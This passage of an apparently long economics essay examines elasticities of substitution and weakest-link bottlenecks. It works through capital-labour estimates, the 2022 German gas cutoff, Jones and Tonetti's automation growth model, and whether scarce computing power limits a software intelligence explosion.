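The capabilities that complement a technology can change as the technology does. In the early 2010s, plants with the most computer equipment gained the most from predictive analytics. McElheran and colleagues found that by 2021, AI use was associated with cloud computing but not with a plant's own computer equipment. This result is about adoption, not gains, but an investor who still judged digital readiness by a plant's own servers could have measured the wrong capability.

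How much the gains from AI depend on expertise can also differ between parts of one job. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* reports a comparison in which AI helped everyone brainstorm equally well, but people from distant fields did 13% worse than experts at carrying out the work.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argue that in most organisations the ability to reorganise work is already the scarce input. A tax authority can use AI to spot suspicious returns, but it must still justify every adverse decision in law and handle the appeals. They also point to the $27 billion that the United States spent on digital hospital records from 2009. More than a decade later, doctors spent about half their day on those records and about a quarter with patients. This example shows that a technology can disappoint after people adopt it, but attributing the disappointment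 to a lack of reorganisation would require a comparison with hospitals that did reorganise their work.

### How to tell a weakest-dimension rule from an average with interactions

Many of these findings fit a weakest-dimension rule, but they also fit a weighted average with added interaction terms:

value = constant + Σ β_d e_d + Σ γ_ij e_i e_j

Even a randomised trial may not distinguish the two. Suppose researchers improve data quality at some firms, staff skill at others, both at a third group and neither at a fourth. The trial then gives four average results. With two capabilities, the formula above has four coefficients, so it can fit any four averages exactly.

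A better trial would score each firm's capabilities beforehand and vary how much each one improves. For firms that start with data quality of 0.3 and skill of 0.6, the table shows the gains predicted by an exact minimum, CES with equal weights and ρ = 5, and the product of the two scores. The product is the formula above with only the interaction term.

| Improvement | Minimum | CES at ρ = 5 | Product |
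|---|---|---|---|
| Skill to 0.9 | 0% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Data to 0.6 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Data to 0.9 | 100% | 96% | 200% |
| Both to 0.9 | 200% | 163% | 350% |

Raising data to 0.6 does little to distinguish the three formulas because all of them predict a large gain. Training staff when skill is not the weak point is a much better test. So is continuing to improve data after it has caught up with skill, because the minimum formula then predicts no further gain. Researchers would also need to study firms that are strong in data and weak in skill. If training helped only those firms and better data helped only the others, it would be hard to argue that one capability matters more everywhere.

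The choice of scoring scale has little effect on comparisons of single improvements. Rescaling can turn a product into a sum, but it cannot turn a 50% gain into zero gain.

None of the studies above randomly assigned improvements in firms' capabilities in this way. The closest is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which follows a large improvement in one early stage through all the later ones. But the developers it studied chose their own tools, and nobody gave a random group of them extra reviewers. It therefore gives evidence on what happens when the strong stage improves, but not on how much releases would rise if the weak stage improved.

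## How low are measured elasticities, and how long do bottlenecks last?

Labour, machines and natural gas have prices and measured quantities, so economists can estimate how easily one replaces another. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below one. When a part or a fuel suddenly becomes scarce, the elasticity can be close to zero for the first few months. It usually rises later, as firms find other suppliers, redesign products and replace equipment.

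### How economists estimate σ

The usual method compares the mix of inputs with their relative prices. For a firm that keeps its costs as low as possible, the CES function implies

log(K/L) = constant + σ log(W/R) + (1 − σ) log(A_L/A_K)

where K is capital, L is labour, W is the wage and R is the cost of using a unit of capital. A_L and A_K are the productivity of a unit of labour and of a unit of capital. Nobody observes these two directly, so researchers have to assume something about them.

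That assumption can determine whether the estimate of σ is above or below 1. *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) reports that in the US private sector, capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2021, while wages relative to the cost of capital grew by 0.9%. If the productivity of labour and the productivity of capital grew at the same rate, σ is 1.7/0.9, or about 1.9. If labour's productivity grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's, σ is 0.5.

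One solution is to find price differences unrelated to technology. Raval (2018), in *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, compares US manufacturing plants in areas with different wages. Peter and Ruane (2026), in *Intermediate Input Substitutability*, use India's tariff cuts of the early 1990s, which were permanent and changed the prices of some materials more than others. Raval's design fails if high-wage areas attract plants with unusual technology, and Peter and Ruane's fails if other reforms favoured particular materials at the same time.

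Disasters cut the supply of an input directly. If a factory loses 20% of a part and its output also falls by 20%, σ is close to zero. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar found that after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, output at the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies fell about as much as their imports from Japan. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that when a natural disaster hit an American supplier, its customers lost sales too, especially if the supplier made a specialised product. Both studies assume that the disaster harmed these firms only by cutting their supplies.

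Other researchers estimate σ as part of a model of many industries. Young fits such a model to annual data for 61 US industries, making what Young calls the "heroic" assumption that random changes in the productivity of capital, labour and purchased inputs are unrelated to one another. In *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?*, Atalay (2014) infers much from what industries buy from one another. In the version published in 2017, Atalay concludes that inputs from different industries are strong complements, with an elasticity near zero.

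### What the estimates show

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average is 0.9, but it falls to 0.3 after they correct for selective publication, the use of comparisons between countries, and the neglect of how firms choose their capital. Arrow and his co-authors also relied on comparisons between countries in 1961.

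Estimates for whole economies vary more. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) lists earlier results from 0.5 to 1.6. Its own estimate, built up from the responses of individual plants, is 0.5 to 0.7 according to Jones and Tonetti.

| Inputs | Study | Evidence | Horizon | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour | Gechert and colleagues | 121 earlier studies | mixed | 0.9 on average, 0.3 after corrections |
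| Capital and labour, within plants | Raval | US local wages | long | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Capital and labour, added up from plants | Oberfield and Raval | US plant data | long | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Capital and labour, by industry | Young | US industry model | annual changes | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| Japanese parts and other inputs | Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar | 2011 earthquake | months | near 0 |
| Specialised supplies and other inputs | Barrot and Sauvagnat | US natural disasters | months | low (customers lost sales) |
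| Goods from different industries | Atalay | US industry model | short | near 0 |
| Eight categories of materials | Peter and Ruane | Indian tariff cuts | years | well above 1 |
| Energy, materials and services | Peter and Ruane | Indian tariff cuts | years | below 1 |

The last two rows come from the same plants and the same reform. Over several years, a plant could replace one material with another quite easily, but not materials with energy or services. We can therefore infer little about broad categories from an estimate for narrow ones. For the eight categories of materials, Peter and Ruane also find much lower elasticities over shorter periods or when price changes are temporary.

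Young's results for purchased inputs are much less certain than those for capital and labour. The elasticity between purchased inputs and the combination of capital and labour is zero in the best-fitting model and 2.46 in the second-best. The elasticity between capital and labour is nearly the same in both.

Capital is also a very broad category. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian finds that in a group of European countries, information technology and intellectual property together are gross substitutes for labour, while traditional capital is a gross complement. Jones and Tonetti note that the share of US business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below one between computers and everything else would produce this fall. The two results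 seem to conflict, but they can both be right because they cover different kinds of capital and different alternatives to it.

Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms can automate some tasks, which makes capital and labour look more substitutable than the tasks themselves are. This is one reason they set σ to 0.3 in their growth model.

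### Why elasticities rise with time

Suppose each machine in a factory needs a fixed amount of gas per unit of output. One tenth of the machines wear out every year, and the factory can choose replacements that suit current prices, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between gas and other inputs. If gas becomes 1% more expensive relative to other inputs, the factory's use of gas relative to those inputs falls by about 0.1% after one year, 0.41% after five years and 0.65% after ten. An economist who measured the response after one year would estimate a σ of about 0.1, although the long-run σ is 1.

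People respond more to a price change when they have time to adjust more things, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. A glassmaker probably cannot switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but German glassmakers made that switch in 2022.

### Why elasticities are higher for whole economies

As the model by Demirer and colleagues showed, an economy can adapt even when each firm in it is rigid. The same is true of capital and labour, because rising wages shift business to plants that use more machines. Leaving out purchased materials, the elasticity for a group of plants is

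σ_group = (1 − χ) σ_plant + χ ε

where ε measures how readily customers switch between plants when prices change. χ measures how much the plants differ in capital's share of their costs. It is the variance of that share across plants, divided by a(1 − a), where a is the average share.

Two plants of equal size with capital shares of 20% and 40% have an average share of 30% and a variance of 0.01, so χ is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05. If σ is 0.4 within each plant and ε is 4, the elasticity for the pair is 0.57. The difference between 0.4 and 0.57 is roughly the gap between Raval's estimates for plants and those of Oberfield and Raval for the larger economy.

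### The dispute over Russian gas

In 2022, Germans argued over how much output they would lose without Russian gas. Russia had supplied about 55% of Germany's gas. On 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists predicted that a complete stop would make the economy 1% to 3% smaller in the following year than it would otherwise have been. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) later compared the prediction with what happened. Moll and Schularick had helped make the prediction, so they were partly judging their own work.

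Industry leaders expected far worse. The head of the chemical company BASF asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Studies paid for by unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12.7%, and the German central bank estimated 5.1%. Many people feared that a gas shortage would stop the production of glass, then bottles, then medicine, and would finally stop hospital care.

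A CES function with two inputs shows why the forecasts could differ so much. Let g be the gas supply as a fraction of its earlier level, and suppose that gas makes up 1% of the value of all inputs and the supply of everything else stays the same. Output, also as a fraction of its earlier level, is then

(0.01 g^(−ρ) + 0.99)^(−1/ρ)

With σ = 0.05, ρ is 19. If the gas supply falls by 20%, the gas term 0.8^(−19) is about 69, the weighted average is 1.68, and output is 0.973. The table gives the loss at other elasticities and the bottleneck share of gas after the cut, which is also the fraction of income the economy would spend on gas.

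| σ | ρ | Loss of output | Share of gas after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinity | 20% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 49 | 12% | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 2.7% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2% | 1% |

The predicted loss is more than four times as large at an elasticity of 0.02 as at 0.05, yet nobody could have told the two elasticities apart by looking at a factory. The loss also depends on the weight of gas, except at σ = 0. If gas made up 2% of inputs, the loss at σ = 0.05 would be about 4.5%.

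The forecast came from a larger model by Baqaee and Farhi, with 30 industries and more than 40 countries, in which firms could import goods that take a lot of gas to make. The largest loss it predicted was 2.3% of national spending. Bachmann and his co-authors raised this to 3% because the model left out some ways a recession can make itself worse.

They also used a simple check based on the bottleneck share. For a large cut in gas, the loss is roughly the average of the shares before and after, times the fall in the logarithm of the gas supply. If imports fell by 30% and the share rose from 1.2% to 4.8%, the average share would be 3% and the loss would be 3% × 0.36, or about 1%. By the same rule, for the loss to reach 12%, Germans would have to spend roughly two thirds of their income on gas.

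### What happened after the gas stopped

Russia began to cut deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, the lost Russian supply equalled 41% of Germany's earlier gas consumption. Additional imports from other countries, especially Norway, replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Germany also used 20% less gas than before. Use fell by 26% in industry and by 17% among households and small businesses.

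The economy grew by almost 2% in 2022, shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of that year, and hardly grew in the first three quarters of 2023. Total industrial production fell only slightly, though it would have fallen by about 26% if every factory had needed gas in fixed proportion to its output.

Firms that used a lot of gas did cut production, by close to 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, paper and metals. These industries make up about 16% of German industrial production, so their losses alone would lower the total by about 3%. But their customers could often buy the same goods abroad. BASF, for example, made much less ammonia at its largest German site and supplied customers from plants in other countries, including the United States. It also told investors that the site could keep running on half its maximum gas needs.

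High prices gave people a reason to adapt, and German policy preserved that incentive. Suppose a household had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gas and the price rose from 5 to 25 cents. The government paid the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80% of the household's past use, or €1,040, however much gas it now burned. Each kilowatt-hour the household saved therefore cut its bill by the full 25 cents. If the government had instead capped the price at 12 cents, each kilowatt-hour saved would have cut the bill by only 12 cents.

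Gas peaked at around 4% of national spending, close to the 4.8% in the economists' check and far below the 41% implied by σ = 0.05. In the two-input formula, a 20% cut and a 4% share correspond to an elasticity of about 0.14 and a loss of only 0.5%. The calculation is rough because many households and firms paid contract prices that lagged behind the market. It also measures how well an economy that could trade adapted, rather than how well its factories did.

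### How much did the outcome prove?

The shock was milder than the name "gas cutoff" suggests. In a comment published with the paper by Moll and colleagues, the economist James Hamilton notes that Germany's pipeline imports fell by more than 40%, but its gas exports to neighbouring countries fell too. Monthly pipeline imports fell by 6 billion cubic metres, while net imports fell by about 2 billion, so Germany never had to cut its own gas use by 40% or more. Hamilton still sees the result as a good example of substitution, because markets spread the shortage over many countries.

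Hamilton's more basic objection is that the two-input calculation assumes all workers and machines stay in use, which rules out a recession in advance. After past rises in the price of oil, Americans bought fewer cars, and the workers and factories that made them stood idle. Moll and colleagues agree that leaving out such effects was probably the biggest gap in the original analysis. They argue that the gas shock did less damage than the oil shocks of the 1970s partly because gas makes up a smaller share of spending.

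Germany's growth in 2022 also does not prove that the loss was small, because nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown with Russian gas. Hamilton points out that German output had barely grown since 2019. But a 12% loss would mean the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%, which is not believable. The evidence rules out the worst forecasts much more firmly than it distinguishes a 1% loss from a 3% loss.

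Moll and colleagues calculate that the mild weather, which many people credited, explains 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours of gas that Germany saved in 2022 relative to what it would normally have used, or about 13%. October was unusually warm, but September and December were unusually cold. Germany also had bad luck. Repairs at French nuclear reactors and a drought that reduced hydropower left Europe short of electricity, so power stations could not save much gas.

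Having more time also helped Germany, which continued to buy Russian gas for five months after the first calls for an embargo. Moll and colleagues estimate that if supplies had stopped on 1 April, Germany would still have finished the winter with its gas stores 25% full, compared with the actual 65%. An earlier stop could still have cost more, and they accept that prices would probably have risen sooner or further.

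### What a fixed low σ leaves out

Using one low elasticity for several years means assuming that nobody finds a way around the bottleneck. Barr does this by applying ρ = 5 (σ = 1/6) to gains over five years. Suppose instead that σ for the manufacturer with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 rose in equal steps from 1/6 in the first year to 1/2 in the fifth.

| Year | σ | Overall score b | Score if σ stays at 1/6 |
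|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

If better forecasts could save $10 million a year and capture depended only on b, the firm would save $23.1 million over the five years instead of $18.7 million. This example uses an invented path for σ because nobody has measured one for capability scores.

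The weak score can also improve. Other gas replaced most of the lost Russian gas, which in the formula raises g, not σ. Similarly, the manufacturer could repair its sales records, which would raise e_d, or its planners could learn to forecast without them, which would raise σ. A model that includes both changes has to avoid counting the same adjustment twice, for instance by raising σ because of a repair that already appears in the data score.

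Some elasticities stay below one even over long periods. Estimates for capital and labour are mostly below one in data covering decades, and Peter and Ruane find the same for energy, materials and services over several years. A constant σ below one is therefore easier to defend for broad inputs such as capital and labour than for particular parts, fuels or software tools.

Taxes and other distortions also reduce output more when the long-run elasticity is higher, because plants that can easily replace one material with another are pushed further from the best mix. Peter and Ruane calculate that such distortions lower India's total output by 29%, 3.5 times the loss in a standard model where the inputs are complements.

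## How much can automation add to growth if some tasks improve slowly?

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why rapid progress in one part of an economy can add less and less to overall growth. Factory workers produce far more per hour than they did a century ago, but a string quartet still takes four players just as long to perform. If people keep wanting concerts, nursing and teaching as well as factory goods, these slowly improving services take up a growing share of work and spending. Overall growth then falls toward the rate at which the services improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

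Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2019. In their model, production consists of many tasks that are gross complements, and machines gradually take over tasks from people. According to Jones and Tonetti, neither machines nor people in that model get better at a given task, and the pace of automation is an assumption. Jones and Tonetti let both improve, at different speeds in different tasks, and use American data to estimate the gap between their average speeds.

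### Machines and people in the same task

Total output Y is a CES combination of the outputs Y_i of all tasks, and either machines or people can do each task:

Y = Z (Σ α_i Y_i^(−ρ))^(−1/ρ)

Y_i = a_i K_i + b_i L_i

K_i is the amount of machinery in task i and L_i the hours of labour. A unit of machinery produces a_i and an hour of labour produces b_i. Z is productivity that affects all tasks alike. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3 in the March 2026 version of their paper, so ρ is 2.33.

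Tasks cannot easily replace one another, but within a task machines and people are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. If a machine costs $30 an hour and weeds three fields in that time, while a worker costs $20 an hour and weeds one, the firm uses the machine because it costs $10 a field instead of $20.

A firm automates a task when a machine can do it for the same cost as a worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to output. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If the machine improves by 4% a year and the worker would have improved by 0.5%, then after twenty years the task costs about half as much as it would with a worker, if wages and machine prices stay the same.

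### The ceiling on output

Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a fraction s of all costs, and nothing else changes. The terms for those tasks vanish from the sum, and output rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/ρ)

This is the upper bound given earlier for a CES function, with the cost share of the remaining tasks as the weight. The table shows output as a multiple of its previous level.

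| Tasks with infinitely productive machines | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (one third) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.3, output less than quadruples even if tasks that make up 95% of costs become free and unlimited. At σ = 0.75, the limit on output is so high that it hardly matters.

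In this calculation, workers whose tasks are automated do no other work. Jones and Tonetti assume that the cognitive third of the economy accounts for half of all labour. If those workers moved to the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, the labour in those tasks would double, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%.

### How much past growth came from automation?

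Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs together. In American private business it grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. In the task model,

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The baseline is the growth of Z plus the average rate at which people get better at the tasks they do. Nobody can observe it directly, so Jones and Tonetti work it out from the effective productivity of labour, which grew by 2.3% a year. Each year machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did, which concentrated the same workforce on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, this concentration alone raises labour's effective productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. Subtracting that from 2.3% leaves a baseline of −0.1% a year.

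People have hardly become better at individual tasks, apart from the effect of more schooling, which the official data already exclude. Machines earned 35% of income on average, so they must have improved faster than people by about (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35, or 3.7 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti get 3.6 from unrounded figures.

The calculation assumes that firms automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

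The figure of 1.7% comes from an AI system. Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list, for each sector, 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed throughout the period. They also asked it to estimate how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals. For private business, the average rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

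The lower bound on the machines' advantage depends heavily on those answers. If automation was actually half as fast, the baseline rises to 1.1% a year and explains nearly all productivity growth, and the lower bound falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Changing σ to 0.1 lowers it only to 2.2.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. Because the tasks are gross complements, the share of income going to machines shrinks as they improve at a fixed set of tasks. By 2023 this share would have been close to zero instead of 42%, and further improvements in the machines would have added almost nothing.

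Without new automation, productivity growth would have been 57% lower at σ = 0.1 and 134% lower at σ = 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen in the second case. In single industries, freezing automation in 1987 reduces growth by between 20% for computers and 57% for motor vehicles. These losses are smaller partly because they cover a shorter period.

Automation's contribution to growth depends on how it is counted, so none of these percentages is definitive. The calculation assumes that inventors would have made the same discoveries if nobody could automate anything new, though they would surely have worked on other problems. If we count only the moment when a task switches to automation, the contribution is zero. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), which summarizes a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts the contribution at around half.

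### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They simulate this model from 2020 at two speeds.

| | Like private business since 1950 | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
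| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite shortly before 2060 |

Infinite income is a mathematical result and means only that the model stops being useful before that date. Income becomes infinite only if machines take over every task, at least in the limit. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

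Whether machines will eventually do every task makes no visible difference for 75 years in the slow simulation. So even if we were sure that some human work will always be essential, we could infer little from the model about growth in this century. The fast simulation is also a poor guide to timing, because it starts with an economy growing at 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual trend.

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number they call Φ (phi). On a steady path, 1% more output pays for enough research and automation to raise income per person by Φ percent. If g is the growth of income per person and n the growth of the population, then

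g = Φ (g + n), so g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

When Φ is above one, growth accelerates without limit. Φ is about 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one. If the population grows by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies that growth will reach 19% a year, but only after a very long time. A Φ of 0.90 would imply 9%, so the model's very long-run growth rate is much less certain than its forecast for the next few decades.

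### Which σ, and which version?

Jones and Tonetti base their estimate of σ = 0.3 partly on the fall since 2000 in the share of income that goes to computers. Slower automation could explain part of that fall, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. In their model, the share rises when computers take over new tasks quickly and falls when they mainly get better at old ones. In the late 1990s, when computing power was also growing fast, the share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%.

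The paper has kept changing. Jones's slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show slightly faster growth in both simulations. Growth in the fast simulation reaches 13%, compared with just under 10% in the March version. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the newest version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), on 23 November.

The elasticity seems to have fallen as well. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, gives it as 0.2. Neely's *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (2026) reports that, in the recent paper, output rises by less than 1% if tasks worth 1% of the economy become ten times as productive, but falls by 68% on impact if they become a tenth as productive. The CES formula gives a 68% loss at σ = 0.2 and a 39% loss at σ = 0.3.

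The loss on impact is the loss before workers and machines can move between tasks. If all of them could move to the broken tasks, the loss at σ = 0.2 would be about 6%. Neely's examples are failures that nobody had time to work around, such as a faulty router at a radio facility in Arkansas that led to a ground stop for flights across the United States.

### Why forecasts differ so much

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply in which Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of economic growth of 10% to 15% a year. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by 2040.

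If machines could do every task, growth could become explosive, because machines would produce more machines and the scarcity of human labour would no longer limit output. Jones and Tonetti assume that a fifth of output goes into new capital, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output. Once people are no longer needed, output is proportional to capital, and both grow by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Growth rises to 11% if the machines become twice as productive, and to 27% if they become four times as productive.

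Moll and Imas agree that an ordinary textbook model can produce such an explosion. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) in effect agrees, tracing most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. But σ can't explain the difference between Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, because both use the same value. In one, income is 13% above trend in 2060, and in the other it goes to infinity.

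Their approximation for Φ helps to separate the two influences:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ))/3%

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the yearly improvement of people, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. In the slow simulation x is 1.7%. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5, with everything else fixed, lifts Φ to 1.3, which is enough for an eventual explosion. By Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the date, 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth), it would come after 167 years. In the fast simulation x is about 4%, and the same formula gives 23 years at σ = 0.3 and 37 years at σ = 0.1. (The full simulation takes about 40 years at σ = 0.3.) So σ can decide whether growth ever explodes, but the pace of automation has more influence on whether anyone now alive will see it.

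Bayesian Investor disputes this pace. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for several decades, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because AI systems now transfer what they learn from one task to another and general-purpose robots will follow. The data behind the historical trend end between 2017 and 2023, so they provide little evidence about whether the trend still holds.

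Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, but this is true only of the elasticity between machines and people. Even if machines do everything, the same CES function still combines the tasks, and the task at which machines improve most slowly can hold back the rest. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be such a limit. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, includes another limit, the extra cost of expanding computing power or other capital quickly.

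Moll and Imas consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Even 4.7% a year would double incomes in 15 years. They argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once: fast automation throughout the economy, continued high spending on the automated goods, enough buyers and investment, an absence of very costly cyberattacks, and AI that automates research. They have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

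Charles Jones takes a position between the camps. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates almost all weak links. After finishing the article, he took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.

We cannot yet tell from the figures how much automation will eventually add to growth. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on overall productivity growth still appears small, which is what one would expect early on whether the eventual effect is large or small.

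### Can people switch to the goods that machines make?

Growth could also exceed the ceiling if people switched from expensive goods that need human work to cheap automated ones. The elasticity of substitution between machine and human tasks could then be above one for the whole economy, even if it is low in the production of every good. But the economy-wide elasticity may not stay that high.

In a hypothetical economy, half of all spending goes to computer games and half to theatre. Machine tasks make up 90% of the cost of games and 10% of the cost of theatre. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between machine and human tasks is 0.3 within each good, and the elasticity between games and theatre is 4. The formula used earlier for groups of plants gives an overall elasticity between machine and human tasks of 2.7.

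Now suppose that building and running the machines takes only a thousandth as much labour per task as before. A forecaster who assumes that the elasticity stays at 2.7 would predict a 660-fold increase in output per hour of work. If each good still needs its human tasks, the actual increase is 19-fold, and it would reach only 21-fold even if the machine tasks took no labour at all. By then almost all spending goes to games, so people can hardly switch any more of it from theatre. Growth is now limited by the difficulty of replacing human tasks within the games themselves, and the overall elasticity has fallen to 0.3.

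If games needed no human tasks, the ceiling would disappear. Explosive growth therefore requires a set of goods that people will accept in place of everything else, and whose production, from mines and power stations to the final sale, has no essential task that improves slowly. Machines don't have to take over every job that exists today.

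## Does scarce computing power hold back AI research?

AI research takes thinking and experiments, and the experiments need a lot of computing power. AI systems already do part of the thinking. If they could do all of it, each improvement in AI would speed up the search for the next one, even if nobody bought another chip. Researchers call this self-sustaining acceleration a software intelligence explosion. Critics reply that testing new ideas would still take computing power, so a shortage of it would hold research back no matter how much thinking went into it. Both sides use the CES function, and they disagree largely because they assume different values of σ.

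### How much faster could research go?

Let K be the computing power a laboratory uses for experiments and L the thinking that people and AI do. Measured relative to today, each equals one now, and research effort is

R = (α K^(−ρ) + (1 − α) L^(−ρ))^(−1/ρ)

If ρ is above zero and L grows without limit while K stays at one, effort approaches the upper bound derived earlier for any CES function:

α^(−1/ρ) = α^(−σ/(1−σ))

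If progress is proportional to effort, this is the greatest possible speed-up. The table shows it as a multiple of today's pace.

| σ | ρ | Computing share α = 1/3 | α = 1/2 | α = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 13 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.83 | 0.2 | 243 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 19,683 | 512 | 38 |
| 1 or more | 0 or less | none | none | none |

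The weight α is computing power's bottleneck share today, which equals its share of the research budget if the laboratory minimizes its costs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put α near two thirds. Forethought's ceilings of 2 to 32 assume a share of one half. With a share of two thirds, the highest ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6.

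The ceiling rises in proportion to computing power, so a laboratory that doubles its chips for experiments also doubles its ceiling.

Even without a ceiling, an explosion is not certain. Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement of algorithms by

dA/dt = θ A^φ R^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects later progress, and λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. If AI can do all the thinking, L grows with A, and an explosion requires the following:

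| Elasticity | Condition |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below one, R stops growing at its ceiling. Progress could then explode only if φ were above one, but in that case human researchers could have caused the explosion on their own. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

At σ = 1, scarce computing power puts no ceiling on research output, but it can still prevent an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put computing's share at about two thirds. This cuts the return to research to about a third of what it would otherwise be, which is too low for an explosion.

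### One set of firms, two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using the method that economists apply to factories, they looked at how computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their main regressions have 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

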